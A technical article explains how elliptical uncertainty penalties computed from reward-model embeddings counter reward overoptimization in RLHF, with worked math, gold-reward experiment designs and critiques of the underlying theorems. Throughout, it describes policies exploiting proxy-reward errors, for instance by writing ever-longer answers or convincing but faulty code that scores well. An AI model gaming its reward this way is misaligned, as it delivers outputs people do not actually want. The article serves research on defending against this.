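# Elliptical uncertainty penalties from reward-model embeddings in language-model RLHF experiments

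## Reward models, overoptimization and gold-reward experiments

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns from those comparisons to give any response a numerical score, and further training pushes the language model towards responses that score well. The score is called the proxy reward because it stands in for what people would actually prefer. Because the reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, it scores some responses too highly, and a language model trained against it tends to drift towards those responses. Elliptical uncertainty penalties are a defence that needs relatively little computation. They lower a response's reward according to how poorly the comparison data cover responses of that kind, as measured in the reward model's internal representation.

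### From comparisons to a score

OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes the usual RLHF procedure. First, contractors write good answers to prompts, and a pretrained model is trained to imitate them, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model then produces several answers to each of many prompts, labelers rank the answers, and a reward model is trained to predict the rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the fine-tuned model, now called the policy, to raise the scores the reward model gives its answers.

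The Bradley-Terry model connects scores to choices. Take a prompt x, a response y_c that the labeler chose and a response y_r that the labeler rejected. If r(x, y) is the score, the model sets

P(y_c preferred to y_r) = σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A one-point lead means a 73% chance of preference, and a two-point lead 88%. Training minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss,

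L = −E[ log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) ) ],

where E is the average over the preference data. Only differences between scores enter the loss. As Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF, points out, adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so the zero point is arbitrary. The InstructGPT team shifted its scores so that human-written answers averaged zero.

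A reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new last layer. Developers remove the layer that turns the model's internal state into next-word probabilities and put in its place a linear layer that outputs one number. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, write the result as

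r(x, y) = φ · e(x, y).

Here e(x, y) is the final-layer embedding, the vector the network computes for the prompt and response together, and φ is the reward head, a weight vector of the same length. They argue that the embedding inherits broad knowledge from pretraining on large amounts of text, while the head depends only on the preference data, so the head is the place to look for unreliable scores. This is a simplification, since reward-model training normally adjusts the embedding as well.

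No reward model predicts human choices with near-perfect accuracy, partly because people disagree. InstructGPT's labelers agreed about 73% of the time, and its reward models predicted the choices of labelers whose data they had not been trained on with about 70% accuracy.

### Two ways to optimize the score

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) was the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm in early RLHF. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the loop. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, a frozen copy of the starting model computes how probable that text was before training, and the combined signal drives a small update to the policy's weights. The objective is

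maximize E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_SFT ),

where π is the policy and π_SFT the fine-tuned starting model. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ). It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy moves away, and the coefficient β sets the price of moving. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gives two reasons for this KL penalty: it discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's outputs close to those the reward model saw in training. Newer algorithms such as GRPO change how the update estimates whether a response was better than average, but they too can work against a reward model with a KL penalty.

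*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) starts from the objective's exact solution, in which the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_SFT(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ). If the reward model overrates a response by δ, that response's weight grows by a factor of exp(δ/β). With β at 0.1, an error of half a point multiplies the weight by about 150. The KL penalty is the same for moving towards an overrated response as for moving towards a good one.

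Best-of-n involves no training. A fixed model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. Selection still changes the distribution of responses users see, and its KL distance from the base model is at most log n − (n−1)/n. Researchers long treated this formula as exact, until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. Best-of-n can at most make it always return the better one, a KL distance of log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The bound is nearly tight when each response is so improbable that n samples almost never contain a repeat, which is normal for long answers. It is about 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000, so even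 a very large search stays fairly close to the base model by this measure.

### Why optimization finds the errors

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that a reward model that overrates every response by the same amount still ranks them perfectly. Errors cause problems when they differ between responses, because selecting for high scores then partly selects for overestimates.

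Suppose each score is the response's true quality plus independent noise. The highest-scoring response is probably good, but noise probably also raised its score. Statisticians call this the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) estimates that the winner's measured advantage exceeds its true advantage by (1 − h²)·s·κ, where s is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real quality, and κ is the number of standard deviations by which the best of n draws typically beats the average. For 16 normally distributed scores, κ is about 1.77. If half of the variance is noise, the winner scores about 1.77 standard deviations above average, but its true quality is only about 0.88 above average on the same scale.

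*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) showed that when quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, expected quality keeps rising with the proxy reward, but more slowly than the score suggests. Such noise can explain why quality falls short of the score, but not why it would decline. For true quality to fall, the errors must have a less favorable distribution or grow as optimization proceeds.

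Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, worked out which shapes are bad enough for best-of-n. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of responses at score quantile u. The expected quality of the winner is then

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du, taken from u = 0 to u = 1.

As n grows, the weight concentrates near u = 1. At n = 64, half of it falls on roughly the top 1% of scores, so a defect too small to affect a reward model's average accuracy can determine which response users receive. Gui and colleagues proved that if the errors do not depend on quality, Gaussian errors never make V(n) decrease as n grows, while heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values are much more common, eventually reduce the quality of the selected response to that of a random one. If the errors are largest for bad responses, even Gaussian errors can make selection worse than picking at random.

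Gui and colleagues rarely found such failures on real candidate pools with checkable answers, and all the failures they found were in code generation. Most of those pools held only 32 responses per prompt, so these results don't cover larger searches. But in a separate test with 256 answers per mathematics problem, no reward model that was given both question and answer produced a statistically supported decline. At ordinary values of n, there may often be little damage for a penalty to prevent.

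PPO is more exposed, because training changes which responses the reward model has to score. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the preference data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and the policy will then write answers longer than any the labelers compared. They expected this kind of failure to account for most of the decline in their experiments, but did not measure its share. It is also the kind of failure that a measure of data coverage is most likely to detect.

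Overoptimization is the stage at which a policy's proxy reward keeps rising while people judge its outputs to be worse. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting in *Over Optimization* because the policy gets better at earning the score even on new prompts, but the score no longer tracks what people want.

### The gold-reward design

The direct way to observe overoptimization is to have people judge the policy's outputs. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, OpenAI researchers trained several policies against one reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty, and had labelers compare the resulting summaries with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavy optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's predictions became negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences. This is good evidence that overoptimization occurs,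 but measuring it this way requires new human labels for each policy.

In 2022, Gao and colleagues avoided the cost of human labeling by using a large reward model in place of the labelers. They treated the score from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward, which they called the gold reward. A policy generated pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the response the gold model scored higher was labeled as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons. They held out 10% for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against a proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n with n up to 60,000. They scored the results with both the proxy and gold models and plotted both scores against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy.

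The proxy reward climbs throughout. The gold reward rises, peaks and falls, and two simple curves fit it well:

best-of-n: gold reward = d · (a − c·d)

PPO: gold reward = d · (a − c·log d)

The constant a describes the early gain and c the later loss; for best-of-n, the peak comes at d = a/(2c). Larger proxies had a smaller c. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. PPO also needed a far larger KL distance than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL distance is a poor measure for comparing the two methods.

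Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty to PPO did not raise the gold reward reached at a given KL distance, and instead acted like stopping the run early. They warned that this finding might depend on training settings, and Lambert states the opposite, that a stronger KL penalty reduces overoptimization at a given distance. Either way, if a new penalty only slows the policy down, stopping the run at the right time would achieve the same thing without it. To show that a penalty does more than this, an experiment has to report a higher peak gold reward or a higher gold reward at the same KL distance.

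*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used the same design at larger scale, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold reward that selection could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Such slow growth suggests that collecting more preference data will not by itself remove the need for other defences. The paper did not test policy training or real human preferences.

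A gold-reward experiment can show whether improvement on the proxy carries over to the target that generated the proxy's training labels. Because the target is easy to query, researchers can trace whole curves and compare methods on identical terms. The experiment doesn't measure whether people would like the results. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any gap between labels and what humans intend, for example when a labeler picks an answer that only looks right. They also worry that reward models resemble one another. If the proxy and gold models both score long or confident answers higher, a policy that exploits this shared bias earns a high gold reward and is counted as a success. The labels are also unrealistically clean, because the gold model's labels in the 2022 study were always consistent, whereas human labelers disagree on about a quarter of pairs. A penalty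 that raises the gold reward has therefore passed a necessary test on errors that come from limited data and a small proxy, but it still needs human evaluation.

### Pessimism

Uncertainty penalties apply a general remedy called pessimism, which scores a response by a lower bound on its reward instead of the best estimate. If the reward model gives response A a score of 2.0, give or take 1.5, and response B a score of 1.6, give or take 0.3, the lower bounds are 0.5 and 1.3, so B ranks higher. Theory gives some reason to expect this to work. As Aouad and colleagues recount, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proved in 2023 that a policy trained on the plain reward estimate can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds, provided the preference data cover the relevant responses well enough. In practice, the uncertainty is hard to obtain because a standard reward model outputs a single number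 and, as Hahami and colleagues stress, no measure of its own uncertainty. One can train several reward models and measure how much they disagree, which takes more compute, or compute an elliptical uncertainty from the final-layer embedding of the existing model. In both cases the penalty helps only if it is larger where the reward model overestimates the reward, since deducting the same amount from every response leaves their order unchanged.

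## Computing uncertainty from final-layer embeddings

An elliptical uncertainty combines a response's final-layer embedding with a matrix that summarizes the embeddings in the preference data. Anyone with a trained reward model and the comparisons used to train it can compute this uncertainty without changing the model.

### The calculation

Zhang and colleagues first run every prompt and response in the preference data through the reward model and keep the final-layer embeddings. Each comparison supplies one embedding for the chosen response and one for the rejected response, so N comparisons give 2N vectors of some length d. From these they form the data matrix

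M = λI + Σ ee',

where the sum runs over all 2N embeddings, ee' is the d-by-d outer product of an embedding with itself, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number. They invert M once and store the result. The reward model computes an embedding for every new response anyway, and the width of the uncertainty around its score is

b · √(e'M⁻¹e).

The square root is the elliptical uncertainty, and b is the confidence radius, which sets how many multiples of that uncertainty to allow for. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models in the experiments have embeddings of 4,096 numbers, so M⁻¹ has about 17 million entries, far fewer than the model has parameters.

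A case with two dimensions shows what the formula measures. Suppose the preference data contain 99 embeddings, all equal to (1, 0), and λ = 1. Then M has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A new response with embedding (1, 0) has an uncertainty of 1/√100 = 0.1, and one with embedding (0, 1) has an uncertainty of 1. The embeddings whose uncertainty is exactly 1 form an ellipse that reaches 10 units along the first axis but only 1 unit along the second. It is long in the direction that the data cover well, because a response can go far in that direction before its score becomes doubtful. Real embeddings tilt the ellipse away from the axes, but the principle is the same. If v₁, v₂, … are the perpendicular axes of the ellipse (the eigenvectors of M) and m₁, m₂, … the matching eigenvalues, then

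e'M⁻¹e = (v₁·e)²/m₁ + (v₂·e)²/m₂ + …

Each eigenvalue is λ plus the total squared length of the preference data along that axis.

Without λ, M would have an eigenvalue of zero in any direction orthogonal to every embedding, and it would have no inverse. With λ, a new embedding in such a direction has an uncertainty equal to its length divided by √λ. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.01 in the example raises the uncertainty of (0, 1) from 1 to 10 and leaves that of (1, 0) almost unchanged. λ therefore controls how much more uncertainty an unseen direction gets than a familiar one, and the preference data don't indicate what value it should have.

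M contains no preference labels, so if labelers consistently preferred wrong answers of a certain kind, those answers would still have low uncertainty. The formula also doesn't measure distance to the nearest example. If the data contain many embeddings near (1, 0) and many near (0, 1), then (−1, 1) also has low uncertainty, although nothing in the data resembles it. This is because the formula assumes a linear reward head, and a linear head that scores the first two correctly must also score any linear combination of them correctly.

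### From a confidence region to a bound

Suppose for the moment that the embedding captures everything relevant, so that the true reward is exactly φ*·e for some ideal reward head φ*. Training on a finite set of comparisons gives an estimate φ̂ instead. A confidence region is a set around φ̂ that contains φ* with a chosen probability, say 95%. The region used here is

(φ* − φ̂)' M (φ* − φ̂) ≤ b².

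The reward heads that fit the data well also form an ellipse. It is narrow in the directions where the ellipse of embeddings is long, because plentiful data in a direction allow a precise estimate of the head's weight in that direction.

The left-hand side expands to λ times the squared distance between the two heads, plus the sum, over the preference data, of the squared differences between their scores. M is the right matrix to use because it restricts the region to heads whose scores on the data are close to those of φ̂. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, use this expansion to interpret the elliptical uncertainty as a ratio. The ratio is the largest possible difference between two heads' scores on a new case, relative to how much their scores differ on the preference data.

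The bound on the reward follows in one line:

|φ*·e − φ̂·e| = |M^½(φ* − φ̂) · M^(−½)e| ≤ √((φ* − φ̂)'M(φ* − φ̂)) · √(e'M⁻¹e) ≤ b√(e'M⁻¹e).

The equality holds because M^½ and M^(−½) cancel. The first inequality holds because the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths (the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality). The last step uses the confidence region.

The bound is also tight, because the head φ̂ − b·M⁻¹e/√(e'M⁻¹e) lies on the edge of the region and gives the response a score of φ̂·e − b√(e'M⁻¹e). Subtracting the width from a score therefore gives a pessimistic estimate, the lowest score that any head in the region would assign. But the worst head generally differs between responses, so a per-response penalty combines worst cases that no single head could produce together.

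### From bandits to preference data

The formula comes from research on contextual bandits, problems in which an algorithm is repeatedly given a situation, picks one of several actions and observes the reward for that action only. The algorithm needs to try actions it has little data on, so it *adds* the width to each estimated reward and picks the highest total. Pessimistic RLHF subtracts the same quantity, because it can't collect new preferences to find out whether an unfamiliar response is good.

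Early versions took the features of each action as given. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Contextual Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration*, let a neural network learn the features and computed the width only from its last hidden layer. An earlier method, NeuralUCB, had used the gradients of all the network's weights, which requires a matrix with one row and one column per weight. Using the full matrix is infeasible even for modest networks, so in practice users keep only its diagonal. On one benchmark of 15,000 rounds, the last-layer method took 783 seconds, compared with 19,028 seconds for NeuralUCB, and lost less reward. Zhang and colleagues took their approach from this line of work, and their M has the same form as the bandit matrix. An important difference in the data is that a bandit algorithm observes a reward for each feature vector it adds to the matrix,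 whereas a labeler in RLHF only says which of two responses is better.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, worked out the theory for comparisons. They assumed a fixed, known embedding, a true reward linear in it, and choices that follow the Bradley-Terry model. For each pair they took the difference z between the two embeddings, and they built their matrix from the average of zz' instead of a sum over single embeddings. (Averaging instead of summing only moves a factor of the sample size n between the matrix, λ and b.) They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared error of the learned head, measured by this matrix plus λI, is at most a constant times

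(d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB²,

where B limits the length of the head. The error shrinks as comparisons accumulate and grows with the number of dimensions. The factor γ is the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve at the largest score gap the model allows. If that gap is 5 points, γ is about 0.007, and the guaranteed radius, which is proportional to 1/γ when the first term dominates, becomes very large. This is one reason why experimenters tune b instead of calculating it.

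Zhu and colleagues then chose the policy with the best lower bound. In one problem with four actions, they proved that picking the action with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 of reward on average, no matter how many comparisons are used for the estimate. The pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. They confirmed this in simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, but ran no language models. They warned that their algorithm may not be directly usable when the reward model is a neural network, and suggested instead using penalties that keep the policy near its starting point, such as the KL penalty in InstructGPT.

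Their lower bound contains a reference vector v, which they subtract from the policy's average embedding before measuring its uncertainty. They illustrate this with two actions whose embeddings are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The difference is (0, 1), so comparing the actions gives no information about the first coordinate, and the uncertainty of (1, 1) grows without limit as λ approaches zero. Both actions have the same first coordinate, so the missing information doesn't affect which is better. Subtracting v = (1, 0) removes the shared part and leaves an uncertainty of at most 1. As a rule of thumb, they recommend using the most common embedding in the data as the reference.

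Xiong and colleagues extended this result in December 2023 to the objective that RLHF actually uses, with a KL penalty. They also used differences and a reference vector, and they proved guarantees for two kinds of pessimism. One subtracts a single width, computed from the policy's average embedding. The other is the per-response penalty,

r(x, y) − b · √( (e − v)' M⁻¹ (e − v) ),

with M summed over differences. The average version has the tighter guarantee, because deviations in opposite directions cancel before anyone measures their length. If v is the average embedding of some reference policy, the average version also guarantees a result at least as good as that policy, however poor the data. The attraction of the per-response version is practical, since PPO can use the reduced reward without further changes.

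These theorems are about linear rewards on fixed embeddings. The paper gives good support for the mathematics of the elliptical penalty, but no evidence about whether it works on language models, because none of the experiments included it. Xiong and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter models with variants of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reinforcement-learning step. Their best method reached a gold reward of 2.67, against 2.15 for ordinary DPO, by gathering some of its comparisons on responses from newer policies. They called uncertainty estimation for neural networks an open problem and pointed to ensembles of reward models as the usual workaround.

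### The theorem for neural reward models

Zhang and colleagues tried to close the gap between the linear theory and an actual reward model. Their Theorem 3.1 states that, with probability 1 − δ,

|r*(x, y) − r(x, y)| ≤ b√(e'M⁻¹e) + constant,

where r* is the true reward. It rests on two assumptions about the network. The first is that its layers are infinitely wide. In that limit, training changes each weight so little that the network behaves like a linear model whose features are the gradients of its output with respect to its weights. The second assumption concerns the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that compares every pair of inputs by the dot product of those gradients. It must be positive definite, which means that no input's gradient is a combination of the others', so that suitable small changes to the weights could fit any set of target scores on those inputs.

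Under these assumptions the true reward splits into two parts,

r*(x, y) = φ*·e(x, y) + h(x, y).

The first part is linear in the model's actual embedding. The second, h, accounts for the difference between the network's initial weights and the ideal ones. The proof bounds h, and that bound is the constant in the theorem. Zhang and colleagues then drop this constant, arguing that it does not affect comparisons of uncertainty between responses.

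Dropping the bound on h preserves the order of the upper bounds, but h itself varies from one response to another. Suppose two responses have computed widths of 0.1 and 0.3, and the bound on h is 1. The theorem then allows errors of up to 1.1 and 1.3. The first response has a third of the second's computed uncertainty, yet its score could be wrong by 1.1 while the second is exactly right. The computed width is informative only if h is small compared with it, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that. The proof uses two lemmas from Xu and colleagues, one bounding the size of the gradients and the other the distance between the initial and ideal weights. When the two bounds are multiplied, the network's width cancels. The resulting bound grows with the square root of the embedding dimension times the number of layers, and with how badly the network fits the true reward. The real error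 may be much smaller than this bound, but the bound does not disappear even for an infinitely wide network.

There are two further gaps. First, Xu and colleagues proved their version of the split only for the inputs in the kernel matrix, which in their setting included every action the algorithm could choose. For a language model, the matrix would have to include every response the policy might write during training, not just those in the preference data. Second, their confidence region for the last layer needed a correction for the bias that learned features introduce, and the confidence region in Theorem 3.1 has no such correction.

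As evidence that the assumptions are reasonable, Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that successfully applied tangent-kernel analysis to language-model fine-tuning. This makes the theorem a plausible motivation, but it is not a guarantee for a reward model of finite width. The bandit results show how large the gap between theory and practice can be. Xu and colleagues' analysis requires a network width of at least the cube of the number of rounds to match the performance guarantee of linear bandits. For their 15,000 rounds, that is more than three trillion units, but their networks worked well with a width of 2,000.

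### When the embedding is wrong

The width measures only uncertainty about the reward head. If the reward model gives nearly the same embedding to two programs that differ only in a subtle bug, every head in the confidence region gives them nearly the same score. The width is also small for both programs if the data contain many similar ones. More comparisons would reduce the width further without reducing the scoring error. A policy that learned to write convincing but faulty code could therefore earn a high reward and a small penalty.

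Zhang and colleagues argue that the head is the weak point, citing experiments in which retraining only the last layer on a small, carefully chosen dataset stopped image classifiers and other networks from relying on misleading cues. For this to work, the embedding must already have contained the information needed for a correct answer. But those experiments used fixed datasets, whereas RLHF trains the policy to produce responses that score well, even if the embedding represents them badly.

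The theory also treats the embedding as fixed, although reward-model training adjusts it along with the head. Zhu and colleagues listed finding a valid confidence bound for slowly changing features as an open question. This is less of a problem during PPO, since the reward model is frozen and M stays correct for the embeddings that model produces. However, the same labels were used to train both the embedding and the head, and the standard theory does not account for this reuse.

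Because of linearity, scaling an embedding multiplies its score and its width by the same factor, so the penalty can also fail to limit answer length. Suppose a policy's answers get longer, and this only scales their embedding along a direction u that the data cover well, from u to 2u to 3u. If the penalized score was positive at u, it doubles at 2u and triples at 3u, so the policy still gains by writing more. The penalty limits the runaway length that Gao and colleagues described only if the embeddings of very long answers also turn towards directions with little data.

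### Single embeddings or differences

Zhang and colleagues sum over single embeddings, while Zhu and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues sum over chosen-minus-rejected differences. The two methods can give very different uncertainties, for example when λ = 1 and the data are 100 comparisons, each between a response with embedding (10, 1) and one with embedding (10, −1).

Summing over the 200 single embeddings gives a matrix with 20,001 and 201 on its diagonal. Each difference is (0, 2), so summing over the 100 differences gives a matrix with 1 and 401 on its diagonal. For a new response with embedding (10, 0), the first matrix gives an elliptical uncertainty of 10/√20,001, or about 0.07, and the second gives 10/√1 = 10.

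The second matrix measures how much information the comparisons provide about the head's weights. Both responses in every pair have a first coordinate of 10, so the head's first weight adds the same amount to both scores and cancels from the Bradley-Terry probability. The labels would be equally likely whether that weight was 0, 5 or −5, so its value after training depends only on initialization and regularization. The first matrix nevertheless assigns this weight the lowest uncertainty, because the data contain so many large first coordinates.

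An uncertainty of 10 is not very useful by itself, because every response with a first coordinate of 10 has it. Subtracting a reference vector helps. The table compares three responses with and without subtracting v = (10, 0).

| Response | Single embeddings | Differences | Single embeddings, minus v | Differences, minus v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 0.07 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 |
| (10, 1) | 0.10 | 10.0 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
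| (12, 0) | 0.08 | 12.0 | 0.01 | 2.0 |

Labelers saw the response (10, 1) 100 times. The response (12, 0) differs from the others in a direction that no comparison tested, and if the head's first weight is wrong by one unit, the score of (12, 0) relative to the others is wrong by two. It should therefore have the higher uncertainty. Computing uncertainty from embedding differences, with a reference vector, gives (12, 0) 40 times the uncertainty of (10, 1), but using single embeddings with the same reference vector gives it only a fifth.

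The problem also affects the proof of Theorem 3.1. To obtain the confidence region, Zhang and colleagues follow an argument from Li, Lu and Zhou (2017), in *Provably Optimal Algorithms for Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits*. In that setting each feature vector has its own observed outcome, so a sum over single vectors is correct. In a comparison, the probabilities of the two responses add up to 1, and the terms in the argument collapse to

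G = Σ [ σ(φ̂·z) − σ(φ*·z) ] z.

The proof requires the head's error, measured by M, to be no larger than a multiple of the size of G. In the example, suppose φ̂ exceeds φ* by 1 in the first weight and matches it in the second. All the scores shift equally, so G is zero, but the squared error measured by the single-embedding matrix is 20,001. This violates the inequality, so the derivation of the region fails. The same derivation works with the difference matrix if λ is handled separately, as Zhu and colleagues do.

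Single embeddings can still be useful. They measure how unusual a response looks compared with the reward model's training data, and unusual responses may well have less reliable scores. The single-embedding and difference matrices may also be more alike in real data than in the example, since thousands of pairs on varied topics differ in many ways. Zhang and colleagues did not report results for a difference matrix. But two answers to the same prompt share that prompt and usually the topic, and the single-embedding matrix counts this shared content as tested even though the comparisons could not test it. Without the derivation, the single-embedding width is a heuristic whose value depends on how well it predicts errors in experiments.

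Subtracting the same reference vector v from every embedding e cannot remove what is specific to each prompt. If a large prompt component remains in e − v, it obscures the part that matters. In the table, the uncertainties of (10, 0) and (10, 1) without a reference are both 10.0, because adding a small square to a large one hardly changes the square root. Subtracting the embedding of a reference response to the *same* prompt would solve this, but this requires a reference response for every prompt.

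Later statistical work has continued to use the difference between the two responses' embeddings. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, derive confidence intervals for a reward that is linear in features from a model with its final layer removed, and they allow some labelers to be more reliable than others. Their theory requires the differences, weighted by the labelers' reliability, to vary in every direction of the embedding. The 100 pairs above would violate that condition, as would any preference dataset in which some feature never differs between the two responses.

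### The Bayesian version

The same formula appears in Bayesian linear regression. Suppose that people rated each response with a number equal to φ·e plus normally distributed noise of standard deviation s. Before seeing any ratings, assume that each weight in the head is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance s²/λ. After the ratings, the remaining uncertainty about the head has the covariance matrix s²M⁻¹, with the same M as before, and the standard deviation of a response's predicted score is

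s · √(e'M⁻¹e).

This is the elliptical uncertainty, up to the factor s. Predicting an actual rating, which includes noise, would add s² to the variance. In this derivation, λ is the ratio of the noise variance to the prior variance of the weights, so a small λ expresses the belief that the weights could be large. Zhang and colleagues point out that a Gaussian process, a more flexible Bayesian model, reduces to this regression when it measures similarity by the dot product of two embeddings.

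The two interpretations lead to different values of b. For a single response fixed in advance, a 95% Bayesian interval extends 1.96 standard deviations either way. A confidence region has to contain the whole head, which makes the bound valid for all responses at once. With 4,096 dimensions, a region that holds 95% of the Bayesian probability has a radius of about 65 standard deviations. Because a policy searches over many responses, 1.96 is too small, but a deduction 33 times larger could easily outweigh the reward. Neither calculation determines b, and researchers choose it by experiment.

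Preference data contain choices instead of ratings, so exact Bayesian regression does not apply. The usual substitute is a Laplace approximation. It finds the most probable head φ̂ and fits a normal distribution around it whose spread matches the curvature of the log-probability at that point. For the Bradley-Terry model with a normal prior on the head, the inverse of the covariance matrix is

H = λI + Σ p(1 − p) zz',

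where z is the chosen-minus-rejected difference and p = σ(φ̂·z) is the probability that the model gives to the observed choice. The calculation produces differences automatically, because the likelihood contains nothing else. It also gives each comparison a weight. Li and colleagues give the same kind of weighting for the information in any generalized linear model, and Zhu and colleagues' analysis of rankings puts these logistic weights on embedding differences.

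The weight is largest, at 0.25, when the model gives the two responses equal scores. It falls to about 0.10 when the scores differ by two points and to 0.02 when they differ by four. At four points, the model already predicts the outcome with 98% confidence, so the comparison provides little information about the exact size of the gap. If the learned head scores the two responses in the example two points apart, the second diagonal entry falls from 401 to about 43, and the uncertainty of (10, 1) relative to (10, 0) rises from 0.05 to 0.15. A larger b can compensate for this on average when the matrix is unweighted, but lopsided comparisons still count as much as close ones.

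The weights depend on the reward model's scores, so a model that overestimates the score gap between two responses also gives their comparison too little weight. A Laplace approximation confined to the reward head treats the embedding as fixed, as the original formula does, so it is no better at detecting features missing from the embedding.

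## Using the uncertainty in PPO and adversarial policy optimization

Elliptical uncertainty can be used in policy training in two ways. A per-response penalty lowers each response's reward according to its uncertainty. Adversarial policy optimization (AdvPO) searches the confidence region for the reward head that is least favorable to the policy's responses as a group, and trains the policy on that head's scores. Zhang and colleagues tried both with PPO and argue that AdvPO works better because it is less pessimistic.

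### Penalizing each response

The per-response penalty changes a single step of PPO. After the policy writes a response, the reward model computes the final-layer embedding e and the score r(x, y), and PPO receives

r(x, y) − b·√(e'M⁻¹e)

in place of r(x, y). Everything else, including the KL penalty, stays the same. Zhang and colleagues label this method LWUN-s. With embeddings of 4,096 numbers, the extra work is about 17 million multiplications per response, whereas a 7-billion-parameter reward model performs roughly 7 billion for every token it reads.

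Suppose response A scores 3.0 with an uncertainty of 0.2, and response B scores 3.4 with an uncertainty of 0.9. With b = 0.5, subtracting b times the uncertainty leaves B slightly ahead, at 2.95 against 2.90. With b = 1, A is ahead, at 2.8 against 2.5. Only the difference between the two deductions matters, because PPO compares each response's reward with the expected reward for that prompt.

One can also subtract the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, the NeurIPS 2024 version of the paper by Zhang, Ton and colleagues, identifies the main ensemble penalty in its experiments as a variance penalty. Elliptical uncertainty corresponds to a standard deviation, so a comparison between LWUN-s and that ensemble penalty changes both the source of the uncertainty and the shape of the penalty.

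The choice between a standard-deviation penalty and a variance penalty can matter a good deal. With a coefficient of 1, uncertainties of 0.1, 1 and 3 lower the reward by 0.1, 1 and 3 points under a standard-deviation penalty, but by 0.01, 1 and 9 points under a variance penalty. The variance penalty therefore barely affects mildly unfamiliar responses but heavily penalizes very unfamiliar ones. Its effect also depends on the scale of the rewards. If a developer doubles every score, the standard deviations double too, so the same coefficient still gives the same ranking under a standard-deviation penalty. The variances quadruple, so the coefficient of a variance penalty has to be halved to preserve the ranking.

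Squaring the uncertainty also changes what happens when an embedding grows longer without changing direction, as it might when answers get longer. A standard-deviation penalty grows in proportion to the score, so it can't stop the growth, but a variance penalty grows with the square of the length and eventually outweighs the score. If an embedding u has a score of 2 and an uncertainty of 0.5, a variance penalty with a coefficient of 1 gives t times u a reward of 2t − 0.25t², which peaks at t = 4. The protection is weak where data are plentiful. If the uncertainty at u is only 0.05, the peak moves to t = 400.

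### A variance penalty derived from the KL coefficient

The confidence region leads naturally to a standard-deviation penalty. Hahami and colleagues reach a variance penalty from a different starting point. They treat the reward of a response as a random variable with distribution p, and ask which single number should stand in for it in the RLHF objective. To get a cautious answer, they imagine an adversary who may replace p with any other distribution Q, at a price proportional to the KL divergence between the two:

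r_robust = minimum over Q of { E_Q[r] + β·KL(Q ‖ p) }.

The adversary's best choice gives each possible reward a probability proportional to p(r)·exp(−r/β), so it tilts the distribution towards low rewards. Substituting this back gives

r_robust = −β · log E_p[ exp(−r/β) ].

If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the tilted distribution is the same bell curve moved down by σ²/β. The KL divergence between two normal curves of equal variance is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ², which here comes to σ²/(2β²). The adversary therefore lowers the mean reward by σ²/β and pays σ²/(2β) for it. The result is

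r_robust = μ − σ²/(2β).

With β = 0.1, the coefficient on the variance is 5. A response with a mean reward of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5 gets an effective reward of 1.75. If the standard deviation is 1 instead, the effective reward is −2.

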